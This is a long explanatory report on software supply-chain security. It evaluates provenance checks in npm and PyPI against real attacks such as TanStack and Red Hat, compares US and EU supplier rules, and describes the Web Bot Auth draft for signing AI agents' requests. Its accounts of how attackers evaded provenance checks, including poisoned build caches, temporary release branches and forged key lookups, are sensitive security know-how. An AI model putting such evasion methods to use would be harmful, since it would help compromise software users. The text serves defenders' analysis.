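One user asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version, so that a fix for version 6 would have to match only earlier version 6 releases. A pnpm maintainer replied that a thief with a stolen token can publish under any version number. A March 2026 attack on axios, a package for sending web requests, supports that reply. Axios's maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker then published a malicious 0.30.4 from the lead maintainer's account. Neither release had provenance, and both named the same account, so the suggested rule would have accepted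 both.

pnpm instead added an age cutoff, which lets users skip the check for older releases. With a cutoff of a year or less, all the popular packages installed, because semver 6.3.1 dates from 2023. But the cutoff also skips any old malicious release that nobody has noticed.

Another package manager, aube, has the same rule but exempts 12 packages by default. Its documentation, *Trust policy downgrades*, stresses that an exemption doesn't mean a package is safe. The list includes semver, ua-parser-js, which attackers used to distribute malware in 2021, and eslint-config-prettier, which attackers used the same way in 2025.

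Maintainers can avoid these false alarms by publishing every release the same way. In April 2026, the maintainers of the package uuid fixed a security flaw in three older versions. They published one fix by hand and the other two through their trusted publisher minutes later, and pnpm blocked only the first. Five days later, they republished the blocked fix through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

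Stronger evidence can cause new false alarms. Newer versions of pnpm rank releases made through npm's staged publishing highest. If a project stages one release, pnpm requires every later release to be staged too. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, five of the seven packages that failed only under a newer version of pnpm had a dependency that had staged one release but not the next.

### Attacks that the rule would have flagged

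Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone had published malicious releases with stolen credentials. The registries had deleted the releases, so he used security advisories and the projects' own reports of the attacks to work out what evidence each release had.

The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. All 17 came from the five attacks on packages that already had provenance or attestations. In the other seven attacks, pnpm had no earlier evidence to compare the malicious release with.

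Most packages that attackers target also have no earlier provenance or trusted publisher. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories since April 2023 and found 1,654 established packages with malicious versions, of which only 289 (17.5%) had either one. That share is uncertain, with an interval of 6.5% to 43.9%, because two large campaigns account for about half of the 289. The rule would have flagged at most 12.0% of the malicious versions.

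As more packages adopt provenance, the rule will have more to compare, but attackers will also have more reason to get around it. pnpm checks whether a release has provenance, not whether the provenance names the right repository. The attackers could have passed the check for 13 of the 17 flagged releases with genuine provenance from a repository of their own. The two malicious axios releases could also have passed. According to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, the attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in browser session and could have used it to register a different trusted publisher.

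The attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. They had little reason to try, since most of the attacks happened before the rule existed. The detection rate therefore applies to attackers who weren't trying to evade the rule.

A registry can refuse suspicious uploads before any user sees them. In the 12 reconstructed attacks, a setting like npm's, which rejects uploads made with a stored token, would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but not the 21 they published after taking over a maintainer's account.

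### Waiting a day before installing

Waiting before installing new releases would have worked better than checking provenance. Half of the reconstructed malicious releases were online for about three hours or less. A strict one-day delay, under which pnpm installs nothing published in the past 24 hours, would have kept out 36 of the 41.

The rule flagged the remaining five, so the two measures together would have caught every release. But those five came from two attacks in which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious releases lacked provenance, so whether the rule would have added anything to the delay depends on that inference. Four of the five were versions of eslint-config-prettier, a package that aube exempts.

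Delaying installation of new releases needs no signatures and doesn't identify anyone, but it works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, security companies find most compromised packages early. If some discoveries depend on people who install new releases immediately, delays would become less effective as more users adopted them.

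Socket, a security company, reports that npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun can now delay installing new releases. pnpm waits one day by default, but it will install a release less than a day old if no older one fits the user's request, so its default is weaker than the delay Santos-Grueiro tested. GitHub's Dependabot service waits three days before proposing routine updates but proposes security updates immediately.

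A delay may cause some organisations very little trouble. A newsroom's engineers explained in a post on pnpm's website (pnpm, 2025) that they weren't always using the latest versions anyway. They also turned on the no-downgrade rule, and they could review an urgent fix and exempt it from the delay.

### Checking the signer's identity

A stricter check would record who signed a package's earlier releases and raise an alert if the signer changed. With keyless signing, the certificate names a repository, a workflow file and a Git branch (a line of development, such as "main") or tag (a label for a particular version, such as "v2.1").

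Santos-Grueiro tested this check on 165 npm and PyPI packages with at least two keyless signatures. Comparing the full identity raised at least one alert for 75.8% of them. Many projects sign from a new tag for each release, so the tag in their identity changes from "v2.1" to "v2.2" even though nothing suspicious has happened. The table shows how the share of packages with an alert falls as the check ignores more of the identity.

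| What the check compares | npm | PyPI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, workflow file and branch or tag | 67.1% | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| The same, but accepting any tag | 48.1% | 14.0% | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file only | 20.3% | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Repository only | 10.1% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Accepting any tag helps much more on PyPI than on npm, because about three quarters of the PyPI packages are signed only from tags, compared with fewer than a fifth of the npm packages. Some tools, including GitHub's, ignore the branch and tag by default, so their users would see fewer alerts than one would expect from the 75.8%.

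None of these versions of the check would have caught the 41 malicious releases, because the check compares two signers and none of those releases had a keyless signature. A user would need to check for both missing evidence and an unexpected signer.

### Valid provenance on malicious TanStack releases

Even together, the two checks protect only against attackers working outside the project's own release workflow. On 11 May 2026, attackers got inside the workflow of TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The malware stole credentials from computers that installed it and tried to spread to other packages its victims maintained. One victim was Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*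 (2026) found that the attackers had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the project's own account of the attack, by Tanner Linsley of TanStack. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated test ran it before any maintainer had approved it. The change tampered with stored files that the release workflow would later reuse. When a maintainer accepted an unrelated change that evening, the release workflow started and loaded the tampered files. The attackers' code then ran inside the workflow and used the workflow's identity to publish the malicious packages.

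The provenance accurately named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, as well as GitHub's build service. The project behind the SLSA framework analysed the attack and found that nothing distinguished these attestations from those on legitimate packages. The build service had recorded where the packages came from, but it couldn't detect that the maintainers hadn't intended to publish them. The Induc malware caused a similar problem on Windows, where developers unknowingly signed programs it had infected.

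The attackers also falsely listed "claude" as the author of their malicious commit, with an invented GitHub email address. Linsley says Anthropic's Claude had nothing to do with it. The attestations were true, but they didn't identify the attackers either.

An outside researcher reported the malware about 20 minutes after the attackers published it. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases. It also couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that other packages depend on. It had to ask npm's security team to remove them, which Linsley says adds hours during which people can still install the malware.

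The quick discovery was partly luck. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and GitHub marked both runs as failed, but the attackers' code had already published the packages. SLSA's analysis points out that an alert for any release from a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. But Linsley warns that a more careful attacker could have left the tests working and stayed hidden for hours longer.

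heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack admitted it had been careless to use the kind of workflow the attackers exploited, which GitHub had warned about for years. TanStack has since replaced that workflow's trigger and stopped reusing stored files between runs. Linsley also criticised trusted publishing for not requiring anyone to review individual releases. Once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the approved workflow can publish.

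Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flagged none of the 119. They made up only about 3% of the malicious versions in his data, but the data cover a period when few packages used trusted publishing. As more registries and maintainers stop accepting stored tokens, attackers will have more reason to target workflows.

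### Isolated builds and other safeguards

Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had attestations at Build Level 3, the highest SLSA build level, but according to SLSA's analysis, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 has requirements for signing keys and for isolating builds, including the stored files that builds share. Each of these requirements would have blocked a step in this attack.

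The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own framework, but the attack clearly broke these rules. In its analysis, the project also acknowledges that Level 3 has limits. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by building its releases with a shared workflow that it didn't write, so its users must trust whoever controls that workflow. And no build level prevents the mistake that let the attackers in, which was running a stranger's code with the project's own privileges.

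SLSA's analysis recommends adding signed records of how each change entered the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it. These records could expose an attacker who slips malicious code into a repository. They probably wouldn't have exposed the TanStack attack. The attackers never changed the main branch, so the records would have accurately described properly accepted changes.

An independent rebuild would have been more useful. Someone else could have built the package from the same source on separate computers and compared the result with the published file. The attackers' code was missing from TanStack's source, so the two would have differed. But Solarin and colleagues found that legitimate packages often differ from their rebuilds too, so a mismatch needs investigation before anyone can call it an attack.

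All this checking takes work, and according to SLSA's analysis, few organisations can check every attestation for all their dependencies. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation do the checking and publish one signed summary for everyone else. That would make verification practical for small teams, but they would be relying on one more organisation's judgement.

### The branch name in the Red Hat attack

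On 1 June 2026, three weeks after the TanStack attack, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. The company's bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), says the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised commits. According to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, the security company Wiz found that the account belonged to a Red Hat employee and that the attackers had bypassed code review.

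BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains why npm accepted the releases. npm checks which repository and workflow file a release comes from, but not which branch. The attackers created temporary branches with their own version of the release workflow and published from those. Red Hat's required reviews did protect its main branch, but the attackers didn't need to change that branch.

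Unlike TanStack's provenance, Red Hat's contained a clue. For one malicious package, it listed a branch that had existed for only about a second. A user who checked only that the provenance was valid and listed a Red Hat repository would have accepted the package. npm has since removed the package, but its provenance remains in Sigstore's public log.

Branch and tag names caused most of the false alarms in Santos-Grueiro's tests, but here the branch name revealed the attack. Checks that ignore branch names would have missed it. A check that accepted any tag but compared branches could have caught it, if Red Hat normally released from a single branch. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, that check still raised alerts for 30.3% of packages.

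An optional GitHub setting lets projects allow releases only from protected branches. BoostSecurity inferred that Red Hat hadn't restricted releases this way, since releases from temporary branches succeeded, but it published its analysis while still investigating. It also thinks npm's staged publishing, another optional safeguard, would have stopped the attack because a maintainer would have had to approve each release.

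Trusted publishing protects a project against stolen npm tokens, but not against attackers who gain access to its GitHub account. BoostSecurity quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan, who says it "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs act for a GitHub user.

Provenance can also stay the same when a project changes hands. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes the polyfill.io case, in which an attacker bought the project's web domain and GitHub organisation. If such a project publishes provenance, the provenance for its new releases can correctly list the same repository and workflow as before the sale.

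### How attestations help investigators

Attestations can still help people investigate an attack. In December 2024, about five weeks after PyPI began producing attestations by default, attackers published four malicious versions of the Python package ultralytics. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the first to 4 December, the second to 5 December and the other two to 7 December. The first was available for about 12 hours.

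PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations showed investigators that the first two versions had come through the project's normal GitHub workflow and not from a stolen upload token. The malicious code was therefore either in the project's source or inserted during the build. Investigators later found that the attackers had tampered with stored build files, much as they did at TanStack 17 months later.

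The second pair had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. The attackers had uploaded them with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. The missing attestations were a useful signal because the project's normal releases had them. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, the no-downgrade rule flagged both versions, but it would have missed the first pair, which had the usual attestations.

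According to deps.dev, a Google service that collects data on open-source packages, responders could use the attestations both during the attack and afterwards. Knowing how the attackers got in told them whether to replace a stolen token or repair the workflow, since neither fix would have solved the other problem.

The attestations didn't identify the attackers, though, because they named only the project's own workflow. In the TanStack case, the advisory links two GitHub accounts to the attackers. One had proposed the malicious change, and Linsley doesn't settle whether the other belonged to a real user or was fake.

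## United States and European Union rules on software suppliers

Governments can put legal pressure on software suppliers, whereas a package registry can refuse a release but can't fine the company behind it. The US government made secure development a condition for selling software to federal agencies, then withdrew the government-wide condition in January 2026. The European Union is making security a condition for selling most software and connected devices in its market, with fines for companies that fall short.

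### The US order of 2021

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds attack became public. In that attack, intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company unknowingly signed the result and sent it to customers. The order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), states that commercial software often lacks adequate controls against tampering.

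Executive Order 14028 directed NIST, the US standards agency, to issue guidance for software suppliers. The guidance had to cover separate systems for building software, stronger logins, automated checks for vulnerabilities and accurate records of where code came from. Suppliers would also give buyers a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The order doesn't list digital signatures among these practices, though a supplier could use them to show that nobody had altered its code.

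The order relied on the government's power as a customer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to make agencies follow the guidance when they bought software. Regulators were also supposed to write contract terms requiring suppliers to comply and to attest that they did. Agencies would then remove noncompliant products from their standing contracts. Removal was the order's strongest sanction, but it depended on a final contracting rule that regulators don't appear to have issued.

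OMB used memoranda instead. In September 2022, M-22-18 required agencies to get a declaration from the supplier before using certain software. In June 2023, M-23-16 extended the deadlines because the form wasn't ready. The cybersecurity agency CISA released the final form in March 2024. Agencies had until June to collect it for critical software and until September for the rest, more than three years after the order.

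### What a supplier signed

The form was called a "self-attestation", but it was a company's declaration about its own practices. The supplier made four main statements, all based on the order's list:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments.
- It made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy.
- It kept provenance records for its own code and for outside components, as far as feasible.
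- It used automated tools or similar processes to check for vulnerabilities.

The chief executive or an authorised employee signed the form for the company. It could cover a single product or everything the company made. A supplier unable to make one of the statements could explain how it was managing the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem. The form included a warning that deliberately false answers could be a crime.

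The attestations that PyPI and npm publish are much narrower. Each ties one file to one build, and a program can check it in seconds. A company could truthfully sign the form and still ship a tampered release the next day, or publish valid provenance for every release while leaving known vulnerabilities unfixed.

Neither the form nor the provenance would necessarily have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The company might have signed the form in good faith, and provenance from its own build system could have looked normal, as TanStack's did.

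The form did identify a company that had made a promise, which a build attestation often doesn't do. An agent's operator could make a similar promise, for example that it supervises its agents and keeps logs, but the promise wouldn't show whether a customer had authorised a particular order.

### The plan to check the declarations

In his last week in office, Biden signed a second order that would have required suppliers to support their declarations with evidence. Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), states that some suppliers had committed to good practices but still left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities in their software.

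Under the plan, suppliers would send CISA a machine-readable declaration, records supporting it and a list of their civilian federal customers. CISA would check every declaration for completeness and keep testing a sample against the records. A supplier could respond if CISA found a problem. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results of these tests with the supplier's name and the software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

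This would still have been an audit of practices. The order didn't require the supporting records to include signed provenance for each build. But a supplier would have had to expect that somebody might check its declaration.

The plan needed new contract terms. Before these were adopted, President Trump deleted the whole plan through Executive Order 14306 of 6 June 2025, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The order kept NIST's work on guidance for secure development. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removing them.

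The original form remained in effect for another seven months. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both earlier memoranda in a two-page memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware.

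Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that suit their own risks. They may keep using the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials on request. No later memorandum appears to have restored the government-wide rule. Neither the June 2025 order nor M-26-05 revoked the 2021 order, so its goals still stand in late 2026, but without the requirement that had put them into practice.

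### Little evidence on whether the form worked

Vought gives no figures for what the form cost or how many suppliers signed it, and the January 2025 order gives no figure for how many suppliers broke their commitments. So the public arguments for checking the declarations and for abolishing them both rest mainly on assertion.

One law firm's article, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), reports that the form had created some uncertainty for contractors. The new policy may not remove that uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that agencies may change their requirements for suppliers. A company that sells to ten agencies could face ten sets of questions, a problem the 2021 order had tried to reduce by standardising contract terms.

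Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the 2021 order had no visible effect on signing in package registries. That finding doesn't establish whether the form changed what federal suppliers did, because the study's data ended three months before the form came out and most volunteer maintainers don't sell to the government.

### Who answers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", such as phone apps, operating systems, routers and connected toys. It also covers a cloud service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. The Act would therefore probably cover an AI agent built into a smart speaker, but it may not cover one that runs entirely as a separate online service.

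The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name or trademark, even if someone else wrote the code. An importer or distributor that puts its own name on the product takes on these duties too. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially, at least for the part they changed.

The manufacturer must give its name and contact details with the product and sign a declaration that the product complies, which makes it responsible for compliance. It answers mainly to regulators, though consumer groups can also bring collective actions over breaches. For ten years after receiving a product, businesses in the supply chain must be able to tell regulators who supplied it. A regulator can therefore trace a product to a company without relying on a cryptographic key.

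Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The Act sets stricter procedures, which can involve an outside assessor, for products it lists as important, including password managers, operating systems and software that issues digital certificates.

| | US supplier form | EU declaration | Build provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive or authorised employee | Manufacturer or its representative | Usually the build service |
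| What it covers | The company's practices | A product and how its maker handles vulnerabilities | One build |
| How to check it | Ask the company for records | Inspect documents and test the product | Run a program |
| If it is false | Possible prosecution or lost sales | Fines, a recall or a sales ban | No penalty of its own |

The EU declaration is still a company's own statement about itself, but regulators can check it. They can demand the technical documentation, coordinate inspections across countries, and buy products under a false identity to examine them.

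### Integrity, updates and documentation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets goals and lets manufacturers choose how to meet them. A product must protect programs, commands and data from changes the user hasn't authorised, and report any corruption, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. The manufacturer must also have a secure way to distribute updates. Signing is an obvious way to protect both products and updates, but the Act's essential requirements don't mention signatures or build provenance.

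Its rules on updates are more specific. A manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates must normally be free. Where appropriate, they must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. Each update must stay available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later.

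The technical documentation must explain how the manufacturer distributes updates securely and how it produces and monitors the product. It must also include a software bill of materials that lists at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the packages the product uses directly. A malicious package several layers down could therefore be missing from the list. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the list, but a regulator can ask for it.

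This approach creates evidence for regulators rather than for the person installing an update. A user may see the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, but the mark doesn't help her confirm that an update is the one the manufacturer meant to release.

### Open-source projects

The Act applies only to products supplied commercially. It doesn't cover the developer who gives away her photo program if she doesn't make money from it. She can accept donations, as long as she isn't trying to make a profit. If she charges for the program, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising, she becomes a manufacturer and takes on all the duties of one. The Act doesn't cover people who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project.

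Google's Android rule draws the line elsewhere, because it also applies to apps that developers give away.

A company that builds the developer's free code into a product it sells must check that the code doesn't make the product insecure. When it finds a vulnerability, it must tell whoever maintains the code and share any fix it has written. The company might ask the developer for signed provenance as part of its checks, but the Act doesn't require her to provide any.

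The Act places lighter duties on "stewards", the foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source projects meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but they can't be fined.

The Commission may also set up voluntary "security attestation" programmes for open-source software. These would assess whether a project meets the Act's requirements, which a signature on a build can't show.

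### Fines and timetable

The maximum fine for breaching the main security and reporting duties is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for an incorrect declaration of conformity, and €5 million or 1% for giving regulators misleading information. Each member state sets its own detailed rules within this framework.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its main duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from those duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

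Reporting started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers older products. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix, and on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The online reporting system was running by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

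An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or onto its users' computers. A manufacturer whose release workflow was hijacked, or whose signing key was stolen, would therefore probably have to report it and tell the affected users. The reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer finds out, and many owners of stolen Windows signing keys didn't know about the theft. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

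It is too early to judge whether the Act works. Regulators can't yet enforce most of it, and the Commission's first full evaluation isn't due until December 2030.

### A buyer's condition and a condition of sale

The US government could act quickly because it was setting terms for its own purchases. It could introduce or drop the form without a vote in Congress, and it ended the requirement 22 months after releasing the form. Suppliers that had built a system for completing the form may be slower to invest the next time an administration announces such a rule.

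A buyer's influence also depends on whether it can switch suppliers. An agency that relies on one company's operating system can't easily stop using it over a missing form. The 2021 order allowed extensions and, in exceptional cases, waivers, which made the rule workable but weakened the threat to stop using a product. A purchasing rule can also affect software sold to customers outside government, because a company that secures its build system for one buyer will often use the same system for everyone.

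The EU's rule covers far more products than the US one and is harder to withdraw, since repealing it would take new legislation. But it is slow to take effect, with the main duties applying five years after the Commission proposed the Act in 2022. Enforcement could also be weak, and will depend heavily on how many inspectors each country employs.

The two approaches can be combined. The Act lets public bodies set stricter conditions for software they buy, so a European agency could ask for signed provenance even though the Act doesn't require it.

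### Should the law name a technique?

The main argument for naming a technique in a rule is that compliance becomes easy to check. Maven Central, for example, automatically rejects unsigned packages. Under a general rule requiring protection against tampering, an inspector has to judge whether a company's protection is good enough, and a careless company can satisfy the inspector with well-written documents. A specific rule also tells a small company what to do, which it may otherwise have to pay a consultant to find out.

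But a specific rule can outlast the technique it names. A law passed in 2015 might well have required PGP signatures, and maintainers would still be making them today, with many of the same expired and missing keys. Docker's signing tool was a reasonable choice when it came out, but Docker is now shutting it down. Specific rules also encourage suppliers to do only what the rule mentions. Detailed rules on protecting keys didn't stop Fox Tempest, which got past the identity checks instead.

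Vought makes the related argument that no single method suits every agency. This is a good reason not to impose one build process on both a payroll program and a satellite controller, but a weaker reason to stop asking suppliers for evidence. M-26-05 doesn't explain why the form couldn't have been improved.

In the EU, the Act sets the goal, and technical standards describe ways to meet it. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. A manufacturer can use another method but has to show that it works. Standards bodies can also replace an outdated technique without new legislation, much as the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the life of Windows certificates.

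This seems the most sensible option, but manufacturers have to wait for the details. In July 2026, the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months to meet that year's deadlines, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The legal dates didn't move, so any delay leaves manufacturers less time to prepare. The Commission also published guidance that month with 67 practical examples, but the guidance isn't binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

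The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It covers general principles for managing security over a product's life. Later standards will set the detailed requirements for products such as browsers and password managers, and could still make signed updates or build provenance the normal way to comply.

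## Signed web requests from AI agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to put their names on their products, but nobody has to put a name on a request to a website. When the assistant from the coffee-filter example opens a shop's page, it sends a request much like one from a customer's browser. The shop may not notice that an agent sent it, let alone know which company runs the agent. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, would let operators sign their agents' requests.

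### What a website sees

Most requests include a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the name and version of the browser or other program. The term is much older than AI agents. Anyone can put any name there, just as they can in the author field of a Git commit. Some AI agents legitimately give a browser's name because they control an ordinary browser and need pages to display properly.

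The site also sees a network address, which is harder to fake but often identifies someone other than the agent's operator. Many operators rent servers, so the address belongs to a cloud company. An agent that runs on a customer's laptop uses the customer's address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an operator could buy its own addresses, but that this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

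An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each site. This is practical for an agent that visits only a few sites, but not for one that might visit any site on the web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft of 1 September 2026 is the first version since a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, took it on. It may still change. The process has four steps:

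1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs chosen parts of each request with the private key, and adds the signature and the address of the list.
3. The site fetches the list, finds the right key and checks the signature.
4. The site keeps a copy of the list for later requests.

There is no certificate authority, and the operator and the site don't need any earlier contact. The request below orders the coffee filter. Its names and values are invented, and it omits irrelevant headers.

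```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796468400;expires=1796468700;
                 keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mZ3x...:

{"item": "coffee filter", "quantity": 1}
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
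|---|---|
| `POST /orders` | The agent is submitting something to the shop's order page |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the operator publishes its keys |
| The list in brackets | What the signature covers: the shop's domain, the method (`POST`), the page (`/orders`) and the operator's domain |
| `created` and `expires` | The signature is valid from 11:00 to 11:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
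| `keyid` | A hash that tells the shop which key on the list to use |
| `tag` | A label for Web Bot Auth signatures |
| `Signature` | The signature itself, shortened here |
| The last line | The order, which this signature doesn't cover |

### What a valid signature establishes

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that somebody with a key published at assistant.example signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A successful check also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request.

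The signature therefore ties the request to a web address, but identifying the company behind the address requires other evidence. This is easy for a well-known AI company's address, but an unfamiliar address may lead only to a domain registered under a false name.

The draft is mainly meant to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before. The site can then limit how many requests one operator sends, or group its logs by operator. An anonymous developer's signature similarly shows that successive versions of a program come from the same developer.

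The draft leaves out user authentication, authorisation and delegation, so a signature can't show a shop that a particular person allowed a purchase of up to 30 euros. That takes a separate credential. Meunier and Major also warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and suggest keys that stand for a company or a role. In practice, a signature helps identify the agent's operator rather than whoever the agent is acting for.

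Adding a second signature doesn't fill the gap. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through another company's remote browser. The agent signs its request, and the browser then signs the request it forwards, including the agent's signature. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

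Sites can also attribute a valid signature to the wrong operator. Suppose an attacker has visited the shop before, so the shop has saved the attacker's key. The attacker signs a request with that key but gives assistant.example as its address. If the shop searches its saved keys by key ID alone, it will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example. The operator of assistant.example can't detect the mistake, because the shop never fetches that operator's key list. The draft requires sites to look up the address and key together, but a careless site could still accept such a request, just as some antivirus products accepted pasted signatures on Windows.

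### Replay and the request body

Someone who gets a copy of a signed request can replay it (send it again) until the signature expires. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the copy would more likely come from a proxy or a server's logs than from someone listening on the network.

The agent has to sign at least the site's domain or the full address of the page, so a signature copied from one shop is useless at another. But if the agent signs only the domain, someone could reuse a signature from a visit to a product page to place an order at the same shop. The signature in the sample request prevents this by also covering the method and the page.

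Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A site can also ask for a nonce, a value meant for one use, and reject any request that repeats one. The site's servers must then share a record of the nonces they have seen. Meunier and Major's draft lets each site decide whether to check for repeats.

Developers who copy the draft's test examples could easily get the expiry wrong. Most of the examples cover only the required parts and stay valid until 2124 so that they keep working as tests. The draft warns developers not to copy them.

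A signature covers the body of a request, such as an order, only if the agent adds a hash of the body and signs that too. The hash is optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because an agent would have to hold a large upload in memory to calculate it. Omitting the hash is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but it leaves a shopping agent's order unsigned, and the order is the part of the request most likely to be disputed. In the sample, anyone able to alter or replay the request could change the quantity from 1 to 100 and the signature would still be valid. A shop could protect itself by refusing orders that don't include a signed hash.

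### Changing keys and losing them

An operator's identity is its address, so it can change keys without losing its reputation. It publishes the new key next to the old one, then removes the old one. This avoids PGP's problem of telling whether a new key is legitimate, but it also lets anyone who gains control of the address add a key. The buyer of the polyfill.io domain could have taken over the domain's reputation with websites this way.

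The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its list, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies of the list expire, and the operator can't tell them to check sooner. In the draft's sample list, copies last a day. That is much better than the months for which stolen keys have signed malware on Windows, but a thief could still place many orders in a day.

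If a site can't reach the operator's list of keys, it has to keep using the copy it already has. Otherwise a brief failure of the operator's server would have the same effect as the operator withdrawing all its keys.

A Web Bot Auth signature helps a site decide whether to accept a request, but it is weaker evidence if the site and the agent's operator end up in a dispute months later. A user can check an old Sigstore signature against a public log, but Web Bot Auth has no log of the keys an operator has published. Once the operator removes a key, the site has mainly its own records to show that the key was ever there.

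### New addresses and hosted keys

An operator whose agent gets a bad reputation needs only a new web address to start again. Meunier and Major accept this, writing that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Starting again is harder on Windows, where a banned publisher must at least get a new identity past a certificate authority.

Sites could treat unfamiliar addresses with suspicion, as SmartScreen does with new certificates. That would make it harder to start again under a new address, but it would also penalise honest newcomers.

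A small operator may not want to keep a server available to every site its agent visits. The draft lets operators publish keys on an ordinary web page as well as at the fixed address, so a hosting company could publish keys for many of them. But the domain would then identify the host, and sites would have to trust the host to list the right keys for each customer. An outage at the host could also leave sites unable to attribute requests from any of its customers. Small operators would depend on such a host much as package maintainers depend on GitHub and Sigstore.

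### Who signs and who checks

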